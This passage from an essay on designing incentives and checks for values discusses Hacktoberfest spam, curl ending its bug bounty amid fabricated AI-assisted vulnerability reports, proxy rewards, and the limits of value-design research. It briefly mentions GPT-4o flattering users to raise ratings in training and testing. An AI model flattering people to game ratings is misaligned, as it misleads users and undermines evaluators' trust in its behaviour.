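The designers of two schemes in open-source software fixed what they rewarded after launching them. Anyone can read open-source code and propose changes to it, but a project's maintainers, often volunteers, have to review each proposal.

Every October the cloud computing company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, which is meant to support and celebrate open-source software. According to DigitalOcean's *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020), the first event drew 676 people, and by 2020 the company expected hundreds of thousands. Participants who submitted four valid proposed changes, called "pull requests", could choose to receive a T-shirt or have a tree planted.

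A useful change might take days, but adding a few words to a project's introductory page takes a minute. One participant proposed adding the heading "Great Work" to the introductory page of the project behind the HTML Standard, which defines the language of web pages. A maintainer quoted in InfoQ's *hacked off hacktoberfest* (2020) had closed 11 spam requests on a single project that day, each of which notified 485 people, for a total of over 5,000 notifications. DigitalOcean paid for the shirts, but the maintainers had to spend their own time dealing with the spam and had no way to opt out.

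Until 3 October, maintainers had to mark bad requests as spam to stop them counting. DigitalOcean then changed the rules so that no request counted until a maintainer accepted it. A maintainer could do this by labelling the individual request as accepted or, in projects that a maintainer had signed up, by merging, approving or labelling it.

This was a sensible fix because it gave the decision to the people who have to deal with bad contributions. Approval is still a proxy, since a participant could ask a friend to approve trivial changes. When DigitalOcean announced the rule, it could only say it hoped spam would fall. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest* recounts that the organizers also set up a crisis team and later talked with the community.

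*In defence of hacktoberfest* (2020) argued that the shirts had also attracted real contributors, many of whom would probably continue after October. Organizers could test this by counting how many participants were still contributing in, say, January. If hardly any were, the shirts would have produced a month of activity but little lasting support.

### curl's bug bounty

The other scheme paid people to find security flaws in curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. From 2019 the project offered a "bug bounty" of roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, or about 15%, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), a post on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog.

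The rule paid only for confirmed flaws, which looks like a well-designed reward, and it worked as long as a plausible report took a person hours or days to write. AI models made such reports almost effortless to produce. If someone can generate a report in five minutes, and each has a 1% chance of earning $500, an hour's work produces 12 reports that together earn $60 on average. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) says that assessing a report takes anything from hours to several days and usually involves several members of a seven-person team. Even at one hour per report, the team would spend 12 hours assessing what the sender produced in one.

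During 2025 the curl project received a growing number of false vulnerability reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example of one that described a crash that did not happen in a function that did not exist. The project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. It concluded, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that paying for reports had created "too strong incentives" to invent flaws.

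By late February the flood of reports had "dried out substantially", according to *curl security moves again* (2026). But the project had also moved its reporting system from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, and Stenberg suspected that some senders just hadn't found the new address. In March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the junk reports did not come back, so the move was probably not the main cause of the improvement.

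Better AI tools may explain the change. By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Stenberg asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, and more than twenty did, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel. These projects had not all just ended bounties, so the trend had a wider cause. Measuring how much ending the bounty contributed would require comparing curl with similar projects that kept paying bounties.

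By October the false reports were practically gone, but the team was still struggling. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project had received hundreds of reports in the past few months. All were made with some help from AI, and most were accurate. People evidently no longer needed curl to pay them to look for flaws. But they rarely supplied a fix, and a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously false one.

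Many of the flaws also hardly matter. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes AI models trying strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The curl team cannot ignore the results, because the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities lets reporters appeal, and another body can list a flaw that the team declined to list. The team therefore does work that, in Stenberg's view, protects no users. It did not choose the number of catalogued flaws as a proxy for insecurity, and it cannot abolish that proxy.

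Within months of removing a reward that was causing trouble, the project had to redesign its reporting process again for a different reason. On 26 October it began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help to assess them. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit these flaws, and said more changes might follow.

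### Proxies, disagreement and power

The forum's later maths problem is itself a proxy, since a pupil might solve it from memory or ask her sister. It stays useful mainly because nobody gains by solving it. If the company started awarding points to classmates whose pupils succeeded, the easiest way to earn points would be to send the pupil the answer. The same could happen less visibly if managers received bonuses for the forum's success rate.

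No check avoids this problem completely, but a check helps most when it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the reward. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a weak check because flattery could improve users' ratings in the test, just as it did in training. Before its 2018 ranking change, Facebook surveyed people about what kinds of feedback they valued, but apparently not about what the comments should contain. A survey can therefore miss a fault if its questions leave out what the reward will encourage.

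The methods also assume that designers can agree on what to check. Spiekermann and Winkler hold that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, much as geometric principles do, so in their view a chief executive who finds privacy outdated is mistaken. Others define values as whatever people consider important. But even designers who agree that privacy and learning both matter may disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

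Van de Poel has pointed out that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining rankings, applies to such choices. The forum's designers might, for example, compare three options on three values.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions answered | Automatic points | Points from teachers | No points |
| Learning | Points from teachers | No points | Automatic points |
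| Privacy | No points | Automatic points | Points from teachers |

Having teachers award points is the worst option for privacy because they have to read every exchange. Automatic points are better than points from teachers on two of the three values, points from teachers are better than no points on two, and no points is better than automatic points on two. The designers therefore can't choose an option by counting which one wins on more values. They have to judge how much better each option is and how much each value matters, and reasonable people can differ about both.

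Agreement is of little use to people who cannot act on it. In 2018, "Francine", who worked on user experience at a large software company, told Wong that she and other staff had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families. She and a co-worker had drafted a letter objecting to helping the client. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor to do the work instead.

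Francine had identified and reported a problem, as staff are supposed to do under most design methods. Wong concludes that researchers should also redesign companies' decision-making procedures, such as the security and privacy reviews that many already hold. A review of incentives could work the same way, with authority to delay a launch until somebody had looked for the easiest way to earn the reward. OpenAI's promise to let problems with a model's behaviour block its release is similar. The promise's value depends on whether the company keeps it when a delay would be expensive.

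### Evidence that the methods work

There is much more advice on designing for values than evidence that the advice improves products. Belman and colleagues evaluated their course through focus groups and students' design journals. These show that students found the exercises useful and became more alert to values, but not that their games affected players as intended. Flanagan and colleagues left further methods of verification to future work. Spiekermann and Winkler tested their approach in four case studies of their own. Case studies can show that a company can follow the steps and that the steps raise concerns it had missed, but not that its product is better as a result. Wong adds that researchers often test such tools only for usability, in laboratories or classrooms.

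Research on AI has a similar weakness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics. It found 241 that mentioned trustworthiness and selected 43 that contributed to understanding the concept. It then used van de Poel's distinction to record which values these papers described as intended, embodied and realized.

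The most common intended values were transparency (26 papers), fairness (19), and accountability (12). Mehrotra and colleagues report a significant gap between these aims and what systems embody or achieve. For example, developers may add explanations to an AI system to help people judge when to trust it, but the explanations may lead people to trust it without good reason. Mehrotra and colleagues also criticize the literature for attributing such gaps to "design flaws" or "unintended consequences" without examining what causes them.

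Thirty-four of the 43 papers in the review did not explicitly verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness. A later passage gives the proportion as "nearly half", which does not match this count. Of the nine papers that did, five relied on surveys. The lack of testing is less serious than it seems, because about a third of the papers were normative, and a philosophical argument about trust does not need a user trial. The review sampled papers, not AI systems in use, so its figures don't measure how often real systems miss their intended values.

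Mehrotra and colleagues add that companies have little reason to tell customers about faults that would make them trust a product less. This is a reason not to leave all the checking to the company that sells the system. An outside evaluator could, for instance, repeat the forum trial if the company gave it access.

Researchers could test the design methods in much the same way. They could give 40 teams the same brief for a homework forum, randomly assign half to use Values at Play or value-based engineering, and let pupils use all 40 forums for a term. If pupils learned no more from the forums designed with the method, the time spent on it would be hard to justify. Such a trial would be expensive, and teams that know they are in a study may take more care than usual. A cheaper version could stop at the prototypes. People who don't know which teams used the method would look for the quickest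 way to earn points in each one.
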